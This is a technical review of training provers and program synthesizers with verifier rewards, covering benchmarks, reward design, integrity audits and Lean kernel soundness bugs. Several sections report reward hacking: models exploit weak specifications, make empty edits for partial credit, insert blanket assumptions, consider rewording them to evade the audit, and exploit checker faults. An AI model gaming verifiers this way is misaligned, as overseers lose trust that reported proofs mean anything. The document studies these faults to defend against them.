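General models have since caught up with these specialised systems: the agent based on Claude Opus 5 achieved a perfect score on PutnamBench. The comparison with AlphaProof is not entirely fair, because Hubert and colleagues excluded Lean code from the first stage of training, whereas the Opus agent had gained access to some reference proofs. A general model may also have trained on a checker's verdicts, if its developer included formal proofs among its many training tasks.

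### Exact and noisy rewards

Outside formal proof, the program that assigns the reward often makes mistakes. Many systems for mathematics questions compare the final answer with a reference, and may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset in which over 38 per cent of the answers rejected by such a checker were correct. Language models used as judges also accept wrong answers. In one test, between 35 and 67 per cent of wrong answers passed if they began with a phrase about solving the problem step by step. Human graders make mistakes too. Trained annotators graded steps of mathematical solutions for the PRM800K dataset, and *DeepSeekMath* estimates that about 20 per cent of their annotations are wrong.

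The damage depends on whether the mistakes are random. Suppose the oracle accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones, regardless of what they say. A correct answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, but correct answers still earn more, so the model should learn more slowly in the right direction. Cai and colleagues restore the original gap with a corrected reward:

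corrected reward = (observed reward − false-accept rate) / (1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate)

Here an accepted answer scores about 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, so the average score is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO would cancel this correction when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the researchers apply it after the point where that step would normally occur.

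Mistakes that depend on the answer's form are more harmful. In one experiment, the oracle accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 5 per cent of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45 per cent of those in unusual formats. It always gave the same answer the same verdict. Training lowered a small Qwen model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent. With two versions of the correction, the model reached 31.2 and 31.9 per cent.

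Cai and colleagues also compared real sources of reward. The figures are average scores on the same benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 20.3% | 12.6% |
| Fixed rules that compare answers | 31.6% | 15.9% |
| A language model as judge | 27.0% | 8.7% |
| Fixed rules, with a correction for false rejects | 33.7% | 17.3% |

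The language-model judge was the worst source for both models, and left Llama below its starting point. These tests used final answers rather than formal proofs, so they do not measure how much a prover gains from Lean. But they suggest that false accepts are worth avoiding even if that means some false rejects.

With GRPO, wrongly accepted attempts matter more on hard problems. If eight attempts are all wrong and the oracle accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a real proof would in its place. When correct attempts are rare, most of the accepted ones may be wrong, and training makes every accepted attempt more likely. A prover that learns from a sound kernel avoids this problem, although a fault in the surrounding software could have the same effect.

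### What the verdict leaves out

With a reward of 1 or 0, a correct proof gets the same reward whether it has five lines or five thousand. GRPO may even favour longer attempts, because its original form averages the loss over the tokens of each attempt. A failed attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens does. *OR Else* (2026) cites work that identified and corrected a bias towards longer responses.

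Developers who want short proofs need to add a separate incentive for them. Polu and colleagues had their value function favour goals with short proofs, and the average length of the proofs their system found fell from 4.8 to 4.0 tactics over the nine rounds. AlphaProof penalises each tactic for the same purpose. But a proof with fewer tactics is not necessarily easier to read, since one tactic can hide a lot of automatic calculation and a clear argument may need extra steps.

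Neither reward measures whether a lemma will be useful in another proof. Polu and colleagues noticed that the intermediate claims their models introduced were often shallow and barely changed the structure of a proof. Hubert and colleagues describe a similar limit for AlphaProof, which worked with a fixed library of concepts, while research mathematics also requires new definitions and theories. Lean can check that a new definition is well formed, but not whether anyone will want to use it.

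## Can the same signal produce verified programs and repairs?

A proof search works towards one fixed statement, whereas a program search has to find both code and a proof that the code is correct. But when a program is wrong, an SMT-based verifier can often supply an input on which it fails, which is more useful to the search than a bare rejection.

### Synthesis from counterexamples

Counterexample-guided synthesis turns these inputs into constraints on the next candidate:

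1. Propose a program that gives an acceptable result on every input collected so far. At the start there are none, so any program will do.
2. Ask the verifier to prove that the program meets its specification on all inputs.
3. If the proof succeeds, stop.
4. If the verifier finds an input on which the program violates the specification, add that input to the collection and return to step 1.

Find must return the first position of x in an array, or the array's length if x is absent. A search for it might fail twice before it succeeds:

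| Round | Candidate | Counterexample | Candidate returns | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always return the length | search for 7 in [7] | 1 | return 0 on this input |
| 2 | scan from the back and return the last position of x | search for 7 in [7, 7] | 1 | return 0 on this input |
| 3 | scan from the front | none | – | – |

The candidate in round 2 satisfies the first constraint because the first and last positions in a one-element array are the same. The second counterexample excludes every program that returns the last position, however its code is written. A program that always returns 0 would still satisfy both constraints. If the search proposed it in round 3, the verifier could refute it with the counterexample of looking for 7 in [4], and a fourth round would follow.

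The collected inputs are a small test suite, and the candidate in round 2 overfits it as a bad patch overfits a project's tests. But passing these tests doesn't end the search, because the verifier still has to prove the program correct on every input. The input that exposes each overfitted candidate is added to the suite. Angelix, the repair tool that solves for expressions that pass the tests, doesn't add tests to its suite this way.

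The search must end if there are finitely many candidates and the verifier always returns a proof or a counterexample, since each counterexample excludes at least the program that failed on it. Neither condition is certain in practice, and a solver can run out of time before it returns a result.

A failed proof can also yield a state that the program never reaches, because the verifier reasons about a loop only through its invariants. Suppose Find scans from the front, but its only invariant is that the index stays in range. The solver might then report that the loop stops at position 1 of [7, 7], skipping the 7 at position 0. The real loop stops at position 0, so the program already handles this input correctly, and adding it to the collection doesn't help. The program is correct but lacks an invariant. The search can detect this by running the program on the reported input.

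### Repairs from failed proofs

Proof2Fix, the repair tool for Eiffel by Huang and colleagues, collects ten counterexamples for each failed proof by running the verifier with different random seeds. A tool called Daikon then looks for conditions that hold at the start of all ten.

In one example, a clock has a routine that resets the hour to 0 when it equals 24 and otherwise adds 1. The hour must stay between 0 and 23, so the routine goes wrong only at 23, and the common condition is "hours = 23". Proof2Fix builds three kinds of edit around such a condition:

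- It changes the code, for instance by correcting the test in an `if` statement or adding an instruction for the failing case.
- It strengthens the precondition to forbid the failing case.
- It weakens the postcondition or class invariant so that it no longer applies in the failing case.

The tool keeps an edit if the original proof now succeeds and no other proof breaks. For the clock, it replaced 24 with 23. In a second routine, which reset the minutes after 59 but left the hour unchanged, it added a call to the hour routine. Forbidding callers to advance the hour at 23 would also make the first proof succeed, but the clock could then never pass midnight.

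Of the 80 failed proofs, Proof2Fix properly fixed 30, and its success depended heavily on the cause:

| Cause of the failed proof | Failures | An edit verified | Proper fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong expression in an assignment | 25 | 21 | 12 |
| Wrong condition in an `if` statement | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Weak loop invariant or weak postcondition of a called routine | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Missing instruction | 7 | 7 | 3 |
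| Wrong algorithm | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Missing precondition | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong postcondition | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Of the 30 proper fixes, 24 correct wrong assignments or conditions. These faults often affect inputs that can be described briefly, such as "hours = 23". Huang and colleagues report that counterexamples vary widely when an invariant or a called routine's postcondition is too weak, so Daikon finds little in common among them.

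Proof2Fix took 70 seconds per failure on average, but the largest class had only 190 lines. Five of the 80 failures came from bugs in released versions of Eiffel's standard library, and the tool properly fixed two of those.

### Which parts the model writes

Proof2Fix could often obtain a successful proof by changing the specification instead of repairing the code. What a successful proof establishes therefore depends on which parts of the program the search may write:

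| Task | Given | The model writes | A successful proof shows that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | specification and correct code | proof annotations | the given code meets the given specification |
| Code generation | specification | code and annotations | the new code meets the given specification |
| Full generation | a description in ordinary language | specification, code and annotations | the new code meets the model's own specification |

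To annotate Find, the model supplies the two loop invariants. In code generation, it receives the method's signature and three postconditions. In full generation, it might receive only the sentence "return the first position of x in the array" and has to write the specification itself. If the model's specification left out the clause that rules out earlier positions, a program that returned the last position would verify, so model-written specifications need a separate check.

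Code generation ought to be harder than annotation because it includes annotation. But a model that writes the code can choose an algorithm that is easy to verify and change it when a proof fails, while a model that only annotates has to verify the code it was given.

### Results on single functions

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" to mean writing code and proof from a given specification. They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, many of which language models had translated from one language to another. Nine models attempted the tasks that passed quality checks. Each model was allowed five attempts on most tasks and received the verifier's errors after each failure.

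The headline rates of 82, 44 and 27 per cent count every task that at least one of the nine models solved. The best single models did much worse:

| Language | All tasks, best model | All tasks, any model | Verina tasks, best model | Verina tasks, any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% | 15.3% | 25.4% |

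The Lean totals leave out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications. Some of the remaining specifications are also flawed. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent poorly translated.

Code generation in Dafny was harder than annotation for the models of 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 annotated 89.2 per cent of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, but solved 67.0 per cent of 443 tasks from the same collection when it also had to write the code. The difference has since disappeared for the strongest models. Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 up to 20 turns with the verifier, and it succeeded on 97.6 per cent of their DafnyBench code-generation tasks and 95.4 per cent of their annotation tasks.

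Progress on Verina's Lean tasks is harder to judge. In 2025, Opus 4.1 solved 29 of the 189 in the experiment by Bursuc and colleagues, which let models rewrite their code between attempts. The newer Opus 4.6 also proved 29 of its programs correct in the experiment by Amrollahi and colleagues. It had up to 50 attempts at each proof but had to keep the program it had first written. Being able to change the code may help as much as many additional attempts at the proof, but the two experiments differed in other ways as well.

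### Results on whole repositories

Verina's tasks use few definitions of their own, unlike the theorems in a large verified project. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects, including work on compilers, type systems and cryptographic circuits. On average, each theorem depends directly or indirectly on 38 definitions and lemmas from other files in its project, compared with three project definitions in Verina. The model is given the theorem statement and writes only the proof.

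General-purpose models could write eight proofs per theorem and revise each failed proof up to three times. They worked either with a selection of the definitions and lemmas relevant to the human proof, or with as much of the whole project as fitted into the prompt:

| Model | Selected context | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
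| Goedel-Prover-V2 (no external revisions) | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Newer models have appeared since these tests, so the figures may understate what is now possible. Finding the right lemmas was only part of the problem, because the best model still failed on 59 per cent of the theorems when it was given the relevant lemmas. Goedel-Prover-V2, which is trained on competition-style mathematics, did worst. On the two largest projects, Gemini's success rate with selected context fell to 17.6 per cent.

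In a smaller test on 100 of the theorems, Gemini solved 65 per cent when given the statements of earlier lemmas in the same file, and 41 per cent without them. Those lemmas are often intermediate steps that people had already worked out, so the gap suggests that some of the difficulty lies in finding such steps. Harmonic's Aristotle, tested only with the lemma statements, solved 69 per cent.

Tan built a similar benchmark of 190 theorems from a verified cryptography library and also reports weak preliminary results.

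### What went wrong with a simple reward

A program verifier can also supply the reward for training. In Tan's first experiment, a verified Dafny program earned 1, a program that compiled but did not verify earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. The system gave no reward if the model changed the preconditions or postconditions, or switched off verification.

Many tasks were flawed, so the models could pass them without cheating in those ways. One task was meant to compute a packing of cowbells, but its postcondition required only that the result be at least 0. The model wrote a program that always returned 0, and Dafny correctly accepted it. Another task's specification defined a function that computed the required area of a farm, so the model produced a correct program by calling that function, without having to write an algorithm.

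Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 grade each task on its difficulty, how faithfully the specification expressed the intended problem, and how much of the solution it gave away. Filtering by these grades left 1,149 of 2,334 Dafny tasks. Training on these was less stable, and the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 before falling to 0.097.

A later run used a larger model and gave it four attempts per task, showing it Dafny's errors after each failure. The share of held-out tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4 to 31.1 per cent. The thesis compares this result with the 9.7 per cent from the previous run, but that figure is the average reward of a smaller model after one attempt, including partial credit. The comparison therefore does not measure how much the verifier's feedback helped.

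The larger model learned to write better first attempts but hardly learned to repair failed ones. Of 256 logged training episodes that produced a verified program, 242 succeeded at the first attempt. In 293 of the 558 cases where the first attempt failed, the model replaced its code with an empty or nearly empty edit. The reward may have encouraged this, because an empty method that compiles gets the same 0.1 as a program that lacks one invariant.

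### Credit for partial proofs

Ma and colleagues designed a reward that distinguishes between such failures. Their model works on a task for up to 20 turns. In each turn it can run the verifier, execute the program on an input, check whether it has broken any rules, or submit a candidate. The reward depends on the best submission.

The score starts with the obligation ratio, the weighted share of proof obligations that the verifier manages to prove. Each obligation belongs to one of five categories. For category c, let N_c be the number of obligations in the task, e_c the number that fail for the candidate, and w_c the weight. Then

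r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

obligation ratio = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

where the sums include only categories that occur in the task. The weights reflect what the model has to write:

| Category | Weight in code generation | Weight in annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Postconditions | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Preconditions of called methods | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Safety, such as array bounds | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Loop invariants | 0.25 | 1.0 |
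| Termination | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose a code-generation task has three postconditions and some safety obligations, and no other categories. If one postcondition fails and every safety obligation holds, the ratio is

(1.0 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / (1.0 + 0.5) ≈ 0.78

Under these assumptions, a version of Find that returns the last position of x would score 0.78, because it violates only the clause about earlier positions. A program that does not compile scores 0. If a group of eight attempts contained four of each, GRPO would give the first four an advantage of 1 and the others −1. With a reward of 1 for verified programs and 0 for all others, every advantage would be 0.

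The ratio is only a rough guide to how close a program is to a correct one. A version of Find that always returns the length of the array, without reading any elements, violates the same clause and also scores 0.78. The reward therefore adds a bonus of 2 for a complete proof, so a program that is only partly verified always earns less than one that is fully verified.

The environment counts a task's obligations before the model starts. Otherwise the model could add trivial loop invariants, such as `true`, and get credit for proving them.

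For annotation tasks, Ma and colleagues also use hidden probes, which test whether the model's annotations are strong enough to prove each annotation from a reference proof at the same point in the program. For Find, one probe would be that no earlier element equals x. The environment inserts this as an assertion rather than a loop invariant, because the verifier could assume an invariant at the start of each pass, which would help to prove it. Most DafnyBench tasks have no probes left after the environment drops those that hold without any annotations.

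### Rules that outrank the verifier

A model can also obtain a successful proof by changing the question. Ma and colleagues run an integrity audit with two parts on every submission. The specification check compares each clause with the original and rejects any change in meaning, though the model may reformat the text. The proof check looks for commands that make the verifier accept something without proof, such as `assume`. Penalties of 1 for a changed specification and 3 for a failed proof check, together with the bonus, produce this ordering:

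| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof that follows the rules | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Failed proof check | −2 or lower |

The penalty for submitting nothing prevents the model from learning to avoid hard tasks. Failed proof checks get the lowest scores, so the model scores higher by submitting nothing than by assuming the result.

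At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10 and 45 per cent of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size. For the largest model, the rate fell almost to zero. In one episode, the model correctly inferred that the specification was impossible to satisfy and inserted an assumption that made the verifier accept every obligation. After the audit penalised this, the model's reasoning turned to whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

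The proof check detects only the constructs on its list, so a low failure rate does not rule out an unknown loophole. The specification check prevents changes to the original text but cannot improve it. The program that returned 0 in the cowbell task would pass both checks and receive the bonus.

### A second model for the proof

Models are often better at writing code than at proving it correct. Ma and colleagues therefore train one model on annotation, freeze it, and use it as a proof specialist while they train another on code generation. Whenever the second model submits a program, the specialist replaces the program's annotations with new ones. The environment scores both versions and keeps the higher score, so poor annotations from the specialist can't lower the result.

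If the second model submitted a correct Find without invariants, for example, the specialist could supply them. In 165 of 1,589 held-out DafnyBench episodes, only the specialist's version verified, which raised the share of episodes with a verified program from 61.9 to 72.3 per cent. The second model did not appear to come to rely on this help, since it wrote about as many annotations as one trained without the specialist.

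### How much the graded reward helped

The main experiments used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The figures are the shares of held-out DafnyBench tasks for which it produced a verified program that passed the audit:

| Training | Code generation | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Graded reward | 93.5% | 76.7% |

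In code generation, the graded reward outperformed the binary one by 22.5 points. The model reached 88.7 per cent without the specialist, so most of that gain does not depend on it. Imitation made the model worse at both tasks. The reference proofs show finished work but not how to respond to a failed attempt.

For annotation, the advantage of graded rewards over the binary reward was 1.5 points, or two tasks out of 129. Ma and colleagues attribute the benefit of graded rewards to groups in which every attempt fails, where a binary reward provides no signal. That may be right, but it does not explain why the benefit was so much smaller for annotation, where the untrained model had nearly the same success rate.

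The researchers used the same held-out tasks to choose the best checkpoint for each run and to report its results, so all the trained results are probably somewhat too high. This bias is unlikely to explain a difference of 22.5 points.

The second benchmark, SWE-Proof, has 500 tasks based on the GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. Each task includes a specification of the behaviour that the fix requires, and the median specification is 117 lines long. The model writes a small Python program with this behaviour and uses Nagini to prove it correct. Training raised the share of held-out code-generation tasks solved from 56.3 to 100 per cent, and the share of annotation tasks from 3.1 to 68.8 per cent. Nagini can verify nearly half of the 500 reference programs without any annotations, which makes the perfect score less surprising. The annotation tasks exclude those programs.

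On DafnyBench, smaller models gained less than the largest one in code generation but more in annotation. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 41.8 to 50.0 per cent in code generation and from 36.3 to 51.6 per cent in annotation. On SWE-Proof annotation, however, no model of that size or smaller exceeded 3.4 per cent, so partial credit did not help when the task was too hard for the model.

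The largest model also improved on tasks in a language and verifier it had not trained on. Its success rate on Verus code generation rose from 17.2 to 36.6 per cent. Part of the improvement on the Dafny and Nagini versions of the benchmark probably came from learning to use the environment, because the trained model always submitted something and produced fewer invalid commands.

The model trained by Ma and colleagues also got better at recovering from failure. When the first submission failed, the share of DafnyBench code-generation episodes that still ended with a verified program rose from 38.2 to 53.7 per cent during training. In Tan's multi-attempt run, only 3 of 233 held-out episodes recovered this way. The graded reward may explain part of this difference, but Ma and colleagues also used a different model and allowed up to 20 turns instead of four attempts.

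### A verified program and a failed patch

A verified Nagini program does not fix the issue in the repository. Ma and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the model had to submit both a Nagini program with its proof and a patch to the project's actual code. They used the verifier to check only the Nagini program, and ran the project's withheld tests to evaluate the patch.

The tests also supplied part of the reward. A patch earned credit for failing tests it made pass, lost credit for working tests it broke, and received a bonus of 3 if it fixed everything. The model never saw these tests.

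With the specialist, the highest share of patches that passed the tests rose from 59.6 to 72.5 per cent, and the highest share of programs that verified rose from 76.1 to 88.1 per cent. These peaks came at different points in training. When 72.5 per cent of patches passed (79 of 109 tasks), 87.2 per cent of programs verified (95 of 109). In at least 16 tasks, then, the model proved its Nagini program correct but submitted a patch that failed the tests.

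The gap was even larger in the run without the specialist. At its final evaluation, 98 of the 109 programs verified but only 69 patches passed. It had more verified programs than the run with the specialist, but fewer successful patches.

Both runs rewarded the model for patches as well as proofs, so they cannot show whether writing a proof helps a model fix the repository. Finding out would require a third run, trained on patches alone. The withheld tests are also imperfect, since some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct patches and others accept wrong ones. Even with a perfect test suite, nothing in the proof would require the patch to behave like the Nagini program.

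## Can a false proof be accepted?

A proof checker prevents test overfitting only if it never accepts a false proof. Klaus and colleagues assumed that it never does when they wrote in May 2026 that output from an AI "cannot compromise soundness". Two months later, people working with AI models found two faults in Lean's kernel, either of which made it possible to prove any statement, including false ones.

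A single fault in Lean's kernel can make every statement provable, because everything follows from a contradiction. Lean has a proposition, `False`, that should have no proof. A proof of "`False` implies P" is a function that turns a proof of `False` into a proof of P. Since no proof of `False` should exist, the function has no cases to handle, and Lean accepts it for every P. Anyone who gets a proof of `False` past the kernel can therefore prove that 2 + 2 = 5, or that a faulty program meets its specification. Such a fault has a wider effect than a weak test suite, which lets through some wrong programs for one task.

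### Where acceptance can fail

| Layer | How a false proof can pass | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and axioms in the file | a step has no proof, or the file declares a false axiom | list every axiom that the theorem depends on |
| Front end | a fault, or code hidden in the file, misstates the theorem or interferes with the kernel | compare the statement with a trusted copy, and check an export of the proof |
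| Kernel | the kernel omits a test that Lean's logic requires | check the proof with other kernels as well |
| Separate checkers | a checker has its own fault, or has inherited the kernel's | use several current checkers, including one with a proof of its own correctness |

A Lean proof can have gaps even when Lean itself works correctly. Like Isabelle, Lean accepts a file in which the keyword `sorry` replaces a missing proof, though it prints a warning. The keyword `axiom` adds a statement that Lean treats as true without proof. A project can also compile without including the file that holds the proof, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* separates two questions, whether the repository compiles and whether Lean is checking the proof. The audit that Ma and colleagues ran during training guards against similar gaps in Dafny.

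The front end translates what people write into proof terms, sends them to the kernel and displays the result. Lean is also a general-purpose programming language, so a file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns users of one Lean library that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the library could spoil the verification or destroy files. Such code might redefine a symbol so that a theorem looks familiar but means something else, or send the kernel terms that the front end would never produce. A model that only supplies tactics for a fixed theorem has few such opportunities if the system restricts what it may write, but an agent that writes whole files has many.

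### Faults that models have found

A model can learn to exploit a fault without being told to cheat, because reinforcement learning makes every accepted attempt more likely. In 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to exploit a fault in the tools around Lean. Kernels have faults too. In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel.

Patrick Hulin found the first of the July faults in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It concerned opaque declarations, whose values Lean hides from later proofs. The kernel did not check whether these values contained free variables. A free variable of type P amounts to an assumption that P holds, and a proof may use it only while that assumption is in force, so a declaration that keeps one rests on an unstated assumption. The kernel now rejects such values.

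Lean fixed the fault in version 4.32.1 on 22 July, and the release notes (2026) present the danger as limited. To exploit the fault, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The fault did not affect comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

### The Collatz "disproof"

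Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar had produced the supposed refutation with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

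skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes a long account of what went wrong by Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project. The fault lay in the kernel's treatment of inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their elements. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. Because the smaller trees sit inside another type, the list, this definition is nested, and the kernel handles it by generating an auxiliary type. Some types take a parameter that none of their elements uses. When such a type occurred in a nested definition, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression in that position could lead to a proof of `False`.

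The front end does check these parameters, so a user could trigger the bug only by writing a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura describes it as a bug in the implementation, not a flaw in the theory behind Lean. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's repository to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later, and the kernel now checks the parameters.

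A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, also accepted Kumar's proof. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, checked the parameter that Lean's kernel skipped and should have caught the error, but it had an unrelated fault. When an expression picked one field out of a structure, nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. Kumar's proof put an expression that exploited this fault in the position that Lean's kernel ignored. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean fault.

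Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such faults.

Multiplying the error rates of two checkers is misleading because the author of a proof can look for a step that both mishandle. If each checker accepted one false proof in a million, independently of the other, both would accept only one in a million million. When an author is searching for such a step, the risk depends on whether one exists, however rare it would be among proofs chosen at random.

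Separate checkers can also share a bug. The checker lean4lean, which is written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the kernel's code.

### A contradiction from compiled code

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits produced a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that appeared with check marks in Lean's editor. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the kernel was not at fault. The company found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to review Lean's code.

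Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definitions, or it can compile the expression and run it as machine code, which is much faster. The `native_decide` tactic uses the compiled code and adds an axiom that asserts the result. The two methods disagreed on one function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an enormous position, the definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. Combining the two results proved that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's theorem followed from the contradiction.

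The kernel had correctly derived a conclusion from a false axiom. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem revealed this at once. It printed the three on which most Lean mathematics relies, together with a fourth that `native_decide` had added. The standard three are:

- Two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- A proof may pick an element from any type that is not empty.
- When a proof groups related elements into classes, elements that are related belong to the same class.

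The developers merged a fix for a related memory fault about three hours after the report. It took five days to make the compiled function agree with its definition.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

The following procedure combines the main defences:

1. Compile the library in isolation and export its proof terms to a data file. The export is inert, meaning that it contains no programs that could run during the check.
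2. Compare the theorem's statement, and every definition it uses, with a trusted copy.
3. List the axioms that the proof depends on, and reject it if any are not on an approved list.
4. Submit the export to Lean's kernel and to at least one separately written checker.

A comparison between the submitted theorem and the intended one has to include the definitions. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A submission could state it in the usual words but redefine "prime" to mean any positive number. The proof would then be trivial, since every even number n is 1 + (n − 1). Lean would rightly accept this proof, and the list of axioms would contain nothing unusual.

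According to Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, SafeVerify takes two compiled files, one with the trusted statements and the other with the submission, and checks whether the submission proves those statements. PutnamBench's official leaderboard has used it for some entries, and one version can check Seed-Prover's published olympiad solutions. Another tool, Comparator, also checks a submission against the theorem it was supposed to prove. These tools don't help if the trusted statement is itself wrong.

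Each step of the procedure stops some faults and misses others:

| Fault | Layer | Defence that would have worked | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque values | kernel, through code running beside it | checking an export with comparator | the kernel rejects these values |
| Unused parameters in nested types | kernel | a current version of nanoda | the kernel checks the parameters |
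| Unchecked type name | nanoda | a current version of nanoda | nanoda checks the name |
| String extraction | compiled code, through an added axiom | listing the axioms | the compiled function matches its definition |

According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), Kumar's method worked even against comparator, and anyone who may receive malicious proofs should update nanoda as well as Lean. Exporting a proof as inert data protects the kernel from hostile programs, but not from a proof term that exploits an error in the kernel's rules.

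Lean's developers looked for similar errors after the Collatz case. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) list 12 changes to the kernel. Five fix definite soundness faults, including the two from July, and another fixes a possible one. Only two of the five definite faults could affect a user of comparator: the Collatz bug and an error in how the kernel recognised that a type might be a proposition. Most of the other changes made the kernel stricter without fixing any known fault.

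At least one more soundness fault was found afterwards. The kernel keeps a record of expressions it has found to be equal, indexed by short numerical codes called hashes. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, two expressions with the same hash could make a comparison succeed when it would have failed without the record. The developers replaced the record with one that avoids this. An ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger such a fault, but someone could deliberately search for two expressions with the same hash.

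### Many kernels or a smaller one?

De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that independent kernels still work if users keep both up to date, since a false proof needed two distinct bugs to pass both. Slides from the Lean project (2026) argue that independent kernels also help developers, because when two disagree about a proof, one of them has a bug that neither would have revealed alone. Hindustan Times adds that developers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. But kernels written in different languages can still share a design, as lean4lean's inherited bug shows.

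Anyone can submit a kernel to the Lean Kernel Arena, which tests whether each one rejects invalid proofs and accepts valid ones. In late November 2026, the arena had 36 entries, including some written in COBOL, TeX and assembly language. Lean's official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the main suite and accepted all 150 valid ones. Of all the entries, 27 accepted no invalid proof, though some of these declined certain tests, crashed or ran out of time. The other nine each accepted between one and six invalid proofs.

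Several of the 36 entries are versions of the same program, so they are not all independent. One kernel, for example, appears both in its ordinary form and compiled for web browsers. Many of the arena's tests target known mistakes, and a kernel with a new kind of mistake can pass all of them. The official kernel has a perfect score partly because its developers have already fixed the faults that inspired the tests.

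Running extra checkers takes little compute. The arena's largest valid test, the whole of Mathlib, took the official kernel about 34 minutes of processor time. The fastest entry took 63 seconds.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, questions the size of kernels like Lean's. The false Collatz proof prompted his post *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog, Machine Logic. He writes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that another might turn up tomorrow.

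The Collatz bug is a reason to take his question seriously. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a kernel should contain the minimum machinery needed to build and check terms, but Lean's minimum includes inductive types. Four of the 12 kernel changes in version 4.33.0 concern how these types are handled. In Isabelle's standard logic, a program outside the kernel constructs them from simpler rules. If that program makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the construction, so the user gets an error instead of a false theorem. The drawback is that Isabelle has to carry out a proof in the background for every such definition, which takes time.

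A smaller kernel has fewer places for a fault, and a second kernel can catch faults that remain in the first. The two remedies are compatible. A smaller kernel for Lean would have to treat inductive types differently, but anyone can add another checker without changing existing proofs.

### Proving a checker correct

Another option is to formally verify the checker itself by proving that it never accepts a false proof. Two Lean checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with such proofs.

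The guarantee covers false accepts but not false rejects. On the arena's main suite, con-leche accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs. It declined three of them, along with six of the 150 valid proofs. This trade-off suits a search because a valid proof that con-leche declines can go to another checker.

Something still has to check the proof that con-leche is correct. If Lean does this, a bug in Lean's kernel could in principle let through a false claim about con-leche, but only if the proof happened to depend on that bug. This is much less likely than the kernel having a bug somewhere. Con-leche is also compiled before it runs, and the Trail of Bits case shows that compiled code can differ from the definition that people reason about.

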